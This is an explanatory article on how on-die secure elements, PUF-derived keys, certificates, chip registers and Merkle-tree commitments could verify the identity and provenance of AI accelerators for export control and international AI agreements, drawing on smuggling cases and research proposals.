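# On-die secure elements and chip-unique keys for verifying the provenance of AI accelerators

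## What does it take to prove which chip signed something?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as a data-center GPU (graphics processing unit) or Google's TPU (tensor processing unit). Accelerators of the same type are interchangeable for nearly every purpose. Telling them apart matters when someone who doesn't trust the owner needs to know that a message came from one particular accelerator, and not from another one or from an ordinary computer imitating it.

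One way to prove which chip signed something is to use a secure element, a small tamper-resistant circuit that stores a private key (a secret number) and signs data without revealing the key. If every accelerator had a secure element with its own key, a signature would identify one physical chip, and a forger would have to attack the hardware. The secure element can be part of the accelerator's die (the same piece of silicon) or a separate chip on the same circuit board.

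Export enforcers want this kind of proof. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has announced that cloud companies outside the US that specialize in AI hardware must install a tool for verifying the identity and location of their GPUs during US inspections. Buyers want it because counterfeits have become very good. Researchers who plan how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements want it as the basis for a register of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens such a register to nuclear material accounting.

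### Three claims under one word

People use "provenance" for three different claims, and good evidence for one of them can be poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the chip is genuine, meaning that it is a real product of its supposed maker. Thubron's *Repair shop discovers near-perfect fake RTX 4090 with laser-etched VRAM* describes a gaming card that failed this test. Someone had apparently shaved down the memory chips and given them new laser markings, then polished the GPU and etched it as an RTX 4090. The GPU appeared to be the core of an RTX 3080 or 3090, from the previous generation. The repair technician missed the fraud at first and found it only under a microscope. A buyer worried about this kind of fraud needs to know that the chip is a real RTX 4090, but not which individual one it is.

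Proving a chip's identity means showing that it is the specific chip listed in the shipping record, which is a stronger claim than showing that it is genuine. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) discusses a scheme in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces export controls, would pick exported chips at random by serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby US embassy or similar office. An owner who had smuggled a requested chip elsewhere could hand in another of the same model, marked with the requested serial number, and it would pass every test of genuineness.

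The last claim is about data origin, that a particular file, log or measurement came from a particular chip. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that accelerators record traces of their own activity so that inspectors can later work out which AI models an owner has trained. At random moments, the chip's firmware would copy the part of the model held in memory and compute a short fingerprint of it. In one version of the design, the chip then signs the fingerprint with its private key and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The log would be worthless if the owner could produce the same signatures on a laptop. Avellar and Grunewald similarly want cameras used in remote inspections to have a credential stored in their hardware, so that an auditor can check which camera the footage came from.

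### Why a serial number fails

Accelerators already have serial numbers, often recorded in several places. The number on Nvidia's RTX 5090, for example, appears in ink on a metal bracket and again on an internal sticker, and the owner can also read it with a software command, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly denies RTX 5090 warranty over faded serial number*. Manufacturers often burn a number into the chip itself as well, and Shavit's inspectors would start by comparing that number with their list.

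Burning the serial number into the chip makes it harder to alter, but the main problem is that the number never changes, so anyone who has read it once can repeat it on a sticker or in a few lines of software. Worse, the owner has to disclose the number to pass a legitimate check, which gives whoever sees it all they need to impersonate the chip.

A current criminal case shows how simple the alleged methods for passing off fake servers as real ones can be. In the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), prosecutors allege that three men diverted servers full of restricted GPUs to China and staged thousands of non-working replicas where the real ones were supposed to be. Before a government inspection, two people allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and fix them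 to the replicas and their boxes. One defendant, a broker, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Another, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

False labels can also disguise real Nvidia chips. The US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a separate case in which warehouse workers allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on GPUs with the name of a company that didn't exist.

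Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number, then confirming with a cryptographic check on a powered-on chip. They also advise inspectors to make sure the equipment works, which would have exposed the replicas but not a working accelerator with another chip's serial number on it. To detect that, the inspector needs to ask the chip a question whose answer changes every time.

### One exchange, step by step

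Such a question relies on three standard tools.

- A key pair consists of a private key *sk* and a public key *pk* computed from it. Going from *sk* to *pk* is quick. At the key sizes now in use, nobody knows a practical way back with ordinary computers.
- A hash function *H* turns data of any length into a short value, commonly 256 bits. A good one is collision-resistant, which means that nobody can in practice find two different inputs with the same hash.
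- A digital signature is a value computed from the private key and the hash of a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. If a single bit of the message changes, the check fails, and collecting old signatures doesn't help anyone make a new one.

Suppose a verifier (a customer, an auditor or another state) wants to know whether the accelerator at the other end of a cable is chip 4711.

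1. The verifier draws a random number *c* of 256 bits and sends it over. This number is the nonce.
2. The secure element in chip 4711 computes the signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*c*)). The machine sends back *s* together with the chip's certificate.
3. The verifier checks the certificate, which contains the public key *pk*, the identifier 4711 and the manufacturer's signature over both. For this the verifier needs the manufacturer's own public key, obtained beforehand by a route it trusts.
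4. The verifier takes *pk* from the certificate and checks that *s* is a valid signature on the *c* it has just sent. It never accepts that *c* again.

Engineers call this pattern challenge-response. Real chips usually sign the nonce together with a report on their firmware, and the signed report is called an attestation.

Without the certificate, anyone could generate a key pair, sign the nonce correctly and claim that the signature came from chip 4711. If there were no nonce, a forger could record one genuine answer and replay it for years, so the signature would be no better than a serial number. With the nonce, a forger who had stored answers to a billion earlier challenges would have only about a 1 in 10<sup>68</sup> chance of having the answer to the next one.

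A paper on signing documents between two devices, *CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (2026), turns this reasoning into a formal bound. Its challenge is *H*(*c* ‖ *H*(*pk*)), where ‖ joins two strings together, so that an answer fits only one nonce and only one public key. The forger wins if the check accepts a key that did not originate inside a genuine secure element, or accepts an answer that doesn't match a fresh challenge. The result is

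Adv<sup>prov</sup> ≤ Adv<sup>snd</sup> + Adv<sup>cr</sup>

The forger's chance of success is at most the chance of defeating the hardware's attestation plus the chance of finding a hash collision. With a good hash function, the chance of a collision is negligible, so nearly all the risk comes from the hardware, and the proof assumes that this risk is small. The scheme still depends on a trusted party. It replaces the certificate authority (the "CA" of the title, an organization that vouches for other people's keys) with the hardware manufacturer's root key, and the guarantee fails if someone compromises that key.

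A chip also has to be running and connected to take part in the exchange, so nobody can verify accelerators stored in a warehouse this way until they are plugged in.

### Where the key is kept

A correct answer shows only that something with access to *sk* produced it. We can attribute the answer to a particular chip if the key exists only in that chip and can't leave it. The secure element's job is to keep the key there.

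A secure element is a tamper-resistant platform, typically a one-chip microcontroller, that hosts applications and their confidential data, such as keys, according to *Introduction to Secure Elements* (2018) by GlobalPlatform, an industry body that writes specifications for them. It can be a SIM card, a smart card, a memory card, or a chip embedded or integrated in a larger device. Most people carry a few. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* lists many examples, including bank card chips, contactless transport tickets, and the TPMs (trusted platform modules) that help laptops and servers start up with unaltered software.

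*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls a measure "tamper-resistant" if tampering is too expensive for some relevant attackers but not all of them, and "tamper-proof" if no relevant attacker can afford to defeat it. A tamper-evident design lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but doesn't stop it.

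O'Gara and colleagues call the key-holding circuit a "trusted compute/cryptography module". It encrypts, decrypts, signs and checks signatures, and does little else. They describe it as discrete "even when sharing the same die", so a secure element on the accelerator's silicon is still a separate block, with few connections to the circuits that do the AI work. Programs that run on shared circuits leave traces in one another's timing and memory use, and attackers have learned to read secrets from those traces. A separate block exposes fewer of them. It is also small, which makes hidden flaws less likely and makes it more realistic to prove mathematically that the design is free of certain kinds of flaw.

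A trusted execution environment (TEE) is different from a key-holding module, though the two often appear together. A TEE is a protected area of a processor that runs whole programs and shields their data from everyone else on the machine, including its operator. Cloud providers use TEEs to run customers' software without being able to see their data. A TEE may contain a key-holding module for its own signatures, but it is much harder to secure because it must isolate arbitrary programs from the rest of the processor, with which it may share parts such as the cache.

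The small module is enough to prove which chip signed something, but it can't check whether the data it signs is correct. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if the data going in is corrupt, nobody can trust what comes out, even when the module works perfectly.

### When the owner is the suspect

A TPM in a laptop mostly protects its owner against thieves and malicious software. With accelerators, the most likely forger is the owner, who can switch the chip off, take it to a laboratory and work on it for years. Pay-TV companies faced a similar threat when they gave every subscriber a smart card with secrets inside, and Anderson's chapter describes their long fight with pirates who cloned the cards. An accelerator's owner may be able to spend more than those pirates could.

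In Shavit's version of the problem, a "Prover" owns the chips and wants to appear compliant, and a "Verifier" checks whether it is. The Prover will cheat only if it can expect to get away with it. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation, and relies on inspection instead, because most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that would be very hard to hide from someone who examines it later. This depends on the inspector getting to see the damaged chip. In one fleet of 1,056 data-center GPUs that Avellar and Grunewald cite, operators replaced about 0.45% of the units a year because of faults. An owner who ruined a chip while extracting its key could report it as one more failure, unless the rules required owners to hand over failed chips.

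Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume the adversary is one of the most capable states, which possesses the chips and potentially has billions of dollars to spend on evading detection. They consider the private key the main security issue when a chip reports its own location, because another chip can use an extracted key to pose as the original. They want safeguards to make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. Avellar and Grunewald, whose concern is smuggling, set a lower standard. They consider a check useful even if smugglers can evade it, as long as doing so raises their costs. Much of the disagreement over whether a chip's key is "secure enough" arises because people have different adversaries in mind.

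Some evidence suggests that hardware can withstand a well-funded attacker. In 1991, IBM engineers sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organizations. IBM later designed its 4758 cryptographic processor to stop funded organizations, and it was certified to the highest US government level of the time. Anderson writes that his team never worked out how to attack its hardware. But the 4758 was a dedicated security product, wrapped in metal shielding and a membrane that sensed intrusion. An accelerator is much harder to wrap because it draws hundreds of watts and needs constant cooling. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on hardware security concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards, and that the physical protection of today's TEEs was not designed for operators whom the verifier distrusts.

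The verifier may have to distrust the chip's manufacturer as well as its owner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of any scheme that uses a state's own AI chips to help show its compliance. Every certificate depends on trusting the manufacturer, and between rival states the manufacturer may well belong to the other side. A company that kept copies of its chips' private keys could forge a signature from any of them, and the forgery would pass all four of the verifier's steps.

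## How does a chip get a unique key, and who vouches for it?

To trust a chip's signature, a verifier needs to know how the private key got into the chip and who could have copied it on the way. Many companies handle a chip before its buyer does. Nvidia, for example, designs accelerators but pays the Taiwanese foundry TSMC to make them. The foundry prints many dies at once on a silicon disc called a wafer, and other companies often package and test them. According to Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on how buyers could trust a chip without trusting its supply chain, up to ten parties may get access to a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery.

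### From wafer to certificate

OpenTitan is an open-source project that designs secure elements. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes how a new chip gets its key and certificate:

1. While the die is still part of the wafer, a testing machine unlocks it with a password-like token, checks that it works and burns an identification number into its eFuses. An eFuse is a tiny element that the tester can program once and nobody can reset. The tester can then lock the die again for transport.
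2. After packaging, another testing machine unlocks the chip, repeats the tests and switches the chip to its final operating mode.
3. The chip receives or generates a secret, from which it computes its identity key and the matching public key.
4. The chip sends out its public key and identification number, along with an authentication tag.
5. A secure server on the factory floor checks the tag and signs a certificate for the public key.
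6. The chip stores the certificate, and the server sends a copy to a chip register, a list of chips with their public keys.

Without the tag, a dishonest factory worker could submit a public key generated on a laptop and get a certificate that makes the laptop look like a chip. The tag prevents this because computing it requires a secret that only the chip and the server share. OpenTitan doesn't trust the foundry or the packaging company to keep secrets, but it assumes they won't collude to defeat this check.

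Factories also have to guard against theft. In a conference talk, Scott Best (2024), an engineer at the chip company Rambus, calculated that a wafer holds about 28,000 small authentication chips and that a batch of 25 wafers represents a $140 million market. In the process he describes, each stage of production authenticates the chip before writing anything new into it, so a die that skipped a stage should fail at the next one. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes a similar series of locked and unlocked states for Caliptra, an open design for data-center chips.

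### Who could have copied the key?

The simplest way to give a chip a secret is key injection, in which a machine outside the chip generates the secret and writes it into the chip's eFuses or other permanent memory. Whoever runs that machine can keep a copy, and so can anyone who breaks into it. When OpenTitan's server injects secrets, it encrypts them so that only the intended chip can read them. This protects them from the people who run the testing machines, but the server still had access to every secret. A company can promise to delete its copies, but outsiders can't check that it has deleted them all. Flashbots rejects key injection for this reason.

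A chip can also generate its own key, using a circuit that turns electrical noise into random numbers. It keeps the private key and sends out only the public one. Apple's Secure Enclave, the key-holding part of its processors, works this way and stores the private key in eFuses. If the manufacturer builds the chip as designed, nobody sees the private key. The main danger in the factory is test modes, which can let a tester read the chip's internal memory before the final lock. Flashbots suggests wiring the key's storage so that only the random-number generator can write to it, and only after the chip has disabled every other way of reading the generator. Programmed eFuses are also fairly large, which makes them hard to protect from someone who opens the chip later.

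A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that derives a repeatable secret from random manufacturing differences between chips, so the chip doesn't have to store its key. One common type uses SRAM, the fast memory found on most processors. Tiny imbalances between the transistors in each memory cell largely determine whether it settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. The foundry can't control these imbalances, so it can't make a second chip with the same pattern. The chip rebuilds its key from the pattern whenever it starts, and the key disappears when the power goes off. According to Synopsys, which sells SRAM PUFs, its PUF designs are in hundreds of millions of devices. A tester who could read the raw pattern in the factory might still be able to work out the key, so a PUF needs the same protection from test modes as a random-number generator.

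Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, prefers PUFs to stored random keys because an attacker with a good microscope may be able to read eFuses. Flashbots would combine the two methods. A random-number generator can create the key after the chip reaches its operator or an inspector, so no one who handled the chip earlier could have learned the key. The PUF then adds a second key that an attacker would have to obtain.

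### Rebuilding a key from unreliable cells

Some PUF cells don't settle the same way every time. A single wrong bit would produce a useless key, so the chip has to correct errors before it uses the result.

*Hardware-Rooted Device Identity for IoT* (Sisinni, Ferro and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method. During enrollment, the factory set-up step, the chip generates a random secret and repeats each of its bits several times. It then combines the repeated bits with the PUF's output using XOR, an operation that gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The result is the helper data, which the chip can keep in ordinary memory. At each later start, the chip reads the PUF again, XORs the reading with the helper data and takes a majority vote among the copies of each bit to recover the secret.

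Here is how five cells could protect a key bit of 1:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key bit, repeated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cells at enrollment | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Helper data | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cells at a later start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Later cells XOR helper data | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Cell 3 has flipped since enrollment, but four of the five votes are still for 1, so the chip recovers the right bit.

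Someone who steals the helper data, 10010, knows that either the key bit is 1 and the cells were 01101 at enrollment, or the key bit is 0 and the cells were 10010. If every cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the thief can't tell which. If the cells tend to settle at 1, the first possibility is more likely because it contains more 1s, so the helper data reveals part of the key. Designers therefore need cells with very little bias.

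Five votes aren't enough if the cells are very unreliable. Suppose each cell flips 10% of the time, independently of the others, and 15 cells vote on each key bit. The vote goes wrong if at least eight cells flip:

P(wrong bit) = Σ<sub>k=8…15</sub> C(15, k) × 0.1<sup>k</sup> × 0.9<sup>15−k</sup> ≈ 0.003%

P(wrong 256-bit key) = 1 − (1 − P(wrong bit))<sup>256</sup> ≈ 0.9%

This design uses 3,840 cells for one key, yet the chip fails to rebuild the key about once every 117 starts. If an operator restarted 100,000 such accelerators, nearly 900 would have to retry before they could authenticate. Real designs need stronger error-correcting codes, more reliable cells or both.

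If the cells flip only 1% of the time, the same 15-cell vote produces a wrong key less than twice in ten billion starts. Sisinni and colleagues used a PUF that compares the speeds of pairs of small oscillating circuits. Repeated readings differed in up to 2% of bits, and in at most 0.2% after the researchers discarded the least reliable tenth of the comparisons. The PUF recovered a 512-bit key correctly in a million attempts. Readings from different PUFs differed in about 49% of bits, close to the 50% expected by chance. However, these results came from ten copies of the circuit on one reprogrammable chip, and the related temperature tests stopped at 50 °C, which is cooler than an accelerator under load.

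Once the chip has a key pair, it sends the manufacturer a certificate request containing the public key, and the manufacturer signs a certificate without seeing the private key. In the design by Sisinni and colleagues, if the chip can't rebuild the right key at a later startup, it detects that its key doesn't match the certificate and stops.

A chip can have more than one identity even though its PUF is unclonable. Best points out that a manufacturer can enroll the same PUF repeatedly and get different helper data and a different output each time. Sisinni and colleagues use this to replace a chip's key remotely if the key is compromised or its certificate expires. A dishonest manufacturer could use repeated enrollment to register one accelerator as ten. To prevent this, the operator of a chip register needs some way to tell whether two public keys belong to the same chip.

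### An ID that anyone can read

Most chips already carry a number that could help verify their provenance, the Electronic Chip ID (ECID). According to Naci Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the ECID typically records the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on that wafer. No two dies share all three, so the ECID is unique. The foundry burns it into eFuses during wafer test. An inspector can read it without opening the package, through the chip's test port, a set of four or five pins on the circuit board.

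An ECID works well for exposing relabeled chips, one of the uses that *Quantifiable Assurance* (2022) lists. It could have exposed the fake RTX 4090 from the repair shop, because polishing and re-etching an older GPU's surface doesn't change the number inside, but the buyer would have needed a way to look that number up.

Sources disagree about how hard an ECID is to alter. *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019) describes it as susceptible to tampering. Cankaya argues that tampering is very difficult at scale because eFuses change in only one direction. If a programmed fuse counts as 1, a forger can turn 0110 into 0111 but not into 0101. To set any number, the forger would have to open the package and rebuild parts of the circuit with a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. Laboratories can look for traces of this work.

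But a forger doesn't need to alter the fuses, because an ECID can be copied like any other serial number. A small circuit placed between the test pins and the chip could send the inspector a copied ECID, so an ECID can identify a chip but not authenticate it.

In the design described in OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, software and the test port can read the chip's 256-bit device identifier, which may include the lot number and die position, but not its root key. The chip computes its identity key from the root key, the identifier and several other values. If a forger copies the identifier into a chip with a different root key, that chip computes a different identity key, which doesn't match the original chip's certificate.

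Copying can begin in the factory. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) considers a testing company that reads a chip's ID during registration and uses it to register a counterfeit. The proposed defense is to accept each ID only once. This stops the counterfeit only if the real chip registers first; otherwise, the real chip is rejected.

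### A public commitment to private records

A complete list of ECIDs would show how many chips exist, even though an ECID can't prove which chip signed a message. Cankaya thinks TSMC almost certainly has such a list, since it needs one to track manufacturing faults. Cankaya wants TSMC to publish a cryptographic commitment to the list, which is a short value that fixes the list's contents without revealing them.

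The aim is to stop anyone from quietly editing the list later. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing trade secrets. Cankaya argues that an insider with similar access could help smugglers by deleting the records of diverted chips.

The commitment would use a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into one. For four chips with ECIDs A, B, C and D, TSMC would compute

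- a hash for each chip: h<sub>A</sub> = *H*(A), h<sub>B</sub> = *H*(B), h<sub>C</sub> = *H*(C) and h<sub>D</sub> = *H*(D)
- a hash for each pair: P = *H*(h<sub>A</sub> ‖ h<sub>B</sub>) and Q = *H*(h<sub>C</sub> ‖ h<sub>D</sub>)
- the root: R = *H*(P ‖ Q)

TSMC would publish only R. Suppose an insider then deletes chip C's record, so inspectors receive a list of only A, B and D. When they rebuild the tree, they get a different root, because getting R from a different list would require a hash collision. They now know that someone has changed the list, but they can't use R to identify the missing chip or restore its record.

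If a copy of the original tree survives, its holder can prove that C was on the list by revealing h<sub>D</sub> and P. An inspector who finds chip C in an undeclared data center reads its ECID, computes h<sub>C</sub>, then Q, then the root, and compares the result with R. For a list of a million chips, this proof takes only 20 hashes. TSMC would have to mix a secret random number into each chip's hash, because lot and wafer numbers are easy to guess and someone who received h<sub>D</sub> could otherwise identify D by trying every plausible ECID.

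Browsers already rely on the same structure. Certificate Transparency, a public log of website certificates, has recorded more than 2.5 billion of them since 2013, according to Cankaya. Cankaya urges TSMC to act soon because a commitment is more convincing if it was made before the dispute in which someone relies on it.

The list might be false from the start. Cankaya considers this contrived, since somebody would have had to plan secret chips, and pressure TSMC into hiding them, before governments had much reason to want them. That is a good argument for chips TSMC has already made, but a weaker one for future chips, because once the list matters, anyone planning a secret data center has a reason to keep its chips off it.

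Even an honest list doesn't show where chips go after they leave the factory. TSMC acknowledges in its annual report that it has limited information about who ends up using its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China*. The proposal also covers ID numbers but not public keys. In OpenTitan's process, the foundry records the ID at wafer test, but the chip gets its key only after packaging, so somebody else would have to commit to the list that links the two.

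### If the manufacturer cheats

Suppose two rival states have agreed to limit AI training, and one of them controls the company that makes its accelerators. Besides keeping copies of its chips' keys, the company could issue certificates for chips that don't exist, so that its government could claim that thousands of imaginary accelerators were sitting idle. The company could also leave real accelerators off the chip register and send them to a secret data center. Signatures don't help find these unregistered chips, because a verifier can't send a nonce to a chip it doesn't know exists.

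Commercial registers discourage unregistered chips by making them hard to sell. In the *ICtoken* (2024) scheme, the owner of a chip design enrolls each chip on a shared ledger after fabrication and records every later transfer. If a factory secretly makes extra chips, they won't be on the ledger and nobody can sell them under the original brand. This doesn't deter a government that wants accelerators for its own secret project, because it doesn't need to sell them.

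Generating keys on the chip is the natural way to address the problem of copied keys, but how well it works depends on how dishonest the manufacturer is. Bellemare distinguishes an "honest-but-curious" manufacturer, which may try to read the key but builds the chip as designed, from a malicious one, which may change the design. On-chip generation is enough against the curious manufacturer, but a malicious one could replace the random-number generator or PUF with a circuit that computes the key as *H*(*m* ‖ ECID), where *m* is a secret number known only to the manufacturer. The keys would pass any statistical test for randomness, yet the manufacturer could recompute all of them from *m* and its list of ECIDs.

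A possible precedent for this is Dual_EC_DRBG, a US standard for generating random numbers that people have long suspected the National Security Agency of weakening on purpose. Aarne and Petrie (2025) mention this speculation in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which plans how rival states could use security hardware attached to AI chips.

### More than one certifier

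A verifier doesn't have to rely on the manufacturer alone, because some companies already divide the job of certification. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, describes a case in which the chipmaker collects the chip's certificate request and the customer signs it when the chip arrives. With OpenTitan, a chip's owner can add its own certificate and keep its own register, according to OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*.

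Those arrangements protect the owner, but an international agreement would need a certifier that the owner doesn't control. Each state could, for example, sign certificates only for chips that had answered a challenge in front of its own inspectors. The manufacturer could then no longer add nonexistent chips by itself. But if it had kept a copy of a real chip's key, the state's certificate would cover that key too, and the copy would still work. Generating a new key in front of the inspectors would make old copies useless, but it wouldn't help if the manufacturer had rigged the key generator.

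Aarne and Petrie suggest a more radical solution for states that can't agree on a common design. Each device would contain two security processors, one designed and made by each side, and would lock itself if their outputs didn't match. If this approach were used for identity, each accelerator would need two signatures, and neither side could forge both. Countries on neither side could trust the device as long as they believed the two sides weren't colluding. Both sides would have to trust the enclosure that protects the mechanism for comparing outputs. Unless one side let the other put a circuit on its die, at least one of the processors would also have to be a separate part, and somebody would have to make sure that part stayed with its accelerator.

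### Counting what the foundry made

Foundry records give verifiers a second count of chips. If a foundry recorded a million working dies and the designer registered only 900,000 accelerators, someone would have to account for the other 100,000. Some would have failed in packaging or later tests. Aarne and Petrie want failed devices sent to a trusted facility for destruction, which would make it harder to report good chips as scrap.

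The comparison works best when different governments have power over the two companies. A state with its own foundries could have both companies falsify their records in the same way. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose a register of chip factories and some manufacturing equipment, with random on-site inspections. Representatives of each bloc would be present in the factories that make the security processors, and chips would go to randomly chosen testing facilities. Most foundries would be very reluctant to give a rival state's inspectors this much access, because they guard their methods closely.

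### Open designs and opened chips

If the manufacturer publishes the secure element's design, outside experts can check how it generates and stores keys. The OpenTitan and Caliptra projects both publish much of their designs. Experts may still miss a subtle weakness, so Aarne and Petrie want designers to justify every choice to reviewers from all sides.

A published design doesn't prove that the foundry followed it. To check, an inspector has to compare the finished chip with its layout, the geometric pattern that the foundry prints. Foundries treat the layout as confidential because it reveals details of their manufacturing process. Flashbots puts the most advanced process with open design files at 130 nanometers, while the state of the art is about 2 nanometers. As a compromise, a foundry could show the layout to a committee of reviewers, but rival states would each want to choose the members.

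This problem gives a separate secure element an advantage over one on the accelerator's die. The separate chip can have an open layout and use an old, well-understood manufacturing process, whose larger features are easier to inspect. An on-die element has to use the same advanced process as the rest of the accelerator.

Thorough inspection usually means grinding a chip down layer by layer and photographing it with an electron microscope, which destroys it. Inspectors can therefore check only a sample. Aarne and Petrie suggest about one device in 1,000. If *n* chips have been altered and inspectors pick each chip with probability *p*, the chance that they pick at least one altered chip is

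1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each chip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being picked for inspection, the chance of picking at least one altered chip is 10% when 100 chips are altered, 63% when 1,000 are, and 99% when 5,000 are. Sampling is therefore better at protecting a limit on large training runs, which a cheat would need many chips to break, than at protecting secrets that a single altered chip could leak.

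The inspectors also have to recognize the alteration when they see it. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, studied microscope images of chips from four manufacturing processes and found that all four used some logic cells that looked the same but had different functions. In most of these pairs, the two cells did exactly opposite things. Designers can avoid using such cells in a secure element, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still lists matching a scanned chip to its design as an open research problem. Infrared imaging leaves the chip intact but shows much less detail.

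Inspecting a chip can't reveal whether someone copied an injected key, because copying leaves no mark on the chip. Inspection is more useful when the chip generates its own key, because a manufacturer that wants to know the key then has to change the circuit, and inspectors have a chance of finding the change. Neither on-chip generation nor inspection achieves much against a malicious manufacturer without the other.

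This oversight would come too late for accelerators already in data centers. Aarne and Petrie would count those in a census based on chip makers' records. They expect it to find the vast majority, because a fairly small number of companies own most of them. But no rival state watched the manufacturers give these chips their keys, and nobody can now check whether someone kept copies.

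## What does a chip's signature show about the data?

A secure element can sign any short string of bits, not only a nonce. The string could be a count of the arithmetic operations the accelerator has done, the hash of an AI model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a record of a training run, or a model's answer to a user. For example, O'Gara and colleagues suggest using signed counts to help enforce rules that require developers to report training runs above a certain size.

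The verifier chooses the nonce, so it already knows what value the chip should sign. A count or a weight hash comes from a machine that the owner controls, so the verifier also has to ask how that value reached the secure element.

### One signed message, field by field

Suppose a verifier wants a signed record of the model on chip 4711. The weights take up 8.6 gigabytes, the size of GPT2-XL, an old language model with 1.6 billion parameters. (Current models are far larger, so developers split them across many accelerators.)

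1. The accelerator divides the weights into about a million blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes the blocks in parallel and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. The root, *h*, is 32 bytes long.
2. The firmware reads *n*, the number of operations the chip has done in its lifetime. It needs 16 bytes for this, because an 8-byte counter would overflow in about five hours at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.
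3. The firmware adds the verifier's nonce *c* and the firmware measurement *f*, which is a hash of the firmware that the chip loaded at startup. Each takes 32 bytes.
4. The secure element signs the resulting 112 bytes: *s* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*h* ‖ *n* ‖ *c* ‖ *f*)).

Hashing the weights is nearly all of the work. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that an ordinary processor takes up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL. A GPU did it up to 269 times faster, and signing took about 9 milliseconds. Their system signs on the GPU, so it copies the private key into GPU memory. A secure element keeps the key inside the element, but it receives only the 112-byte message, not the weights. Its signature therefore can't show whether *h* was computed from 8.6 gigabytes of real weights or made up by the owner.

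The chip should sign the four fields together, because otherwise the owner could combine today's counter reading with last month's weight hash.

| Field | What the verifier can conclude if the inputs are honest | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight hash *h* | A file that the owner produces later is exactly the one the chip hashed | Who trained the model, and whether the chip ever ran it |
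| Counter *n* | How many operations the chip has done since an earlier reading | What the operations were for |
| Nonce *c* | The chip signed after the verifier sent the nonce | When the chip hashed the weights |
| Firmware measurement *f* | Which firmware the chip loaded at startup | Whether an attacker has taken over since, and what other programs did |

The weight hash is most useful when the verifier has a known hash to compare it with, such as that of a model that has passed a safety test. It is of little use for spotting banned models, because changing a single weight gives a completely different hash.

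A counter needs at least two readings. If they are a day apart and differ by 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup>, and nobody has reset the counter, an Nvidia H100 has averaged about half its rated speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Accelerators already have performance counters to help programmers debug and speed up their code, but O'Gara and colleagues note that users can reset them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as the weakest basis for metering against an adversary. A secure meter would have to keep its count when the power goes off. Flash memory can do that, but it wears out and is too slow to update after every operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count to flash about once an hour and adding a capacitor with enough energy to save the latest value if someone cuts the power.

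The firmware measurement describes the chip at startup, so it doesn't show what happens afterwards. Most CPUs can refuse to execute code from memory that a program can also write to, which makes it harder to inject malicious code. According to *WarpGuard* (2026), GPUs lack this protection. WarpGuard is a research system that traces and hashes the path a GPU program takes as it runs, so that a verifier can compare it with the paths the program should take. The prototype runs on a small embedded Nvidia board and does the tracing in software, because Nvidia GPUs have no publicly available hardware for it. An attacker who controls a GPU program could therefore alter the trace before the CPU reads it.

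### Snapshots the owner can't schedule

Shavit proposed an early plan for using weight hashes to police AI training, in which a chip copies the weights in its memory at random times and signs a hash of them. The timing is random because owners who could choose it would pick a moment when a harmless model was in memory. The owner stores the copied weights. If the chip sends the signed hash to the inspectors' server, it has to wait for an acknowledgment before it resumes work, so the owner can't block the messages and keep using the chip. In a data center with no outside connection, the chip can instead keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to.

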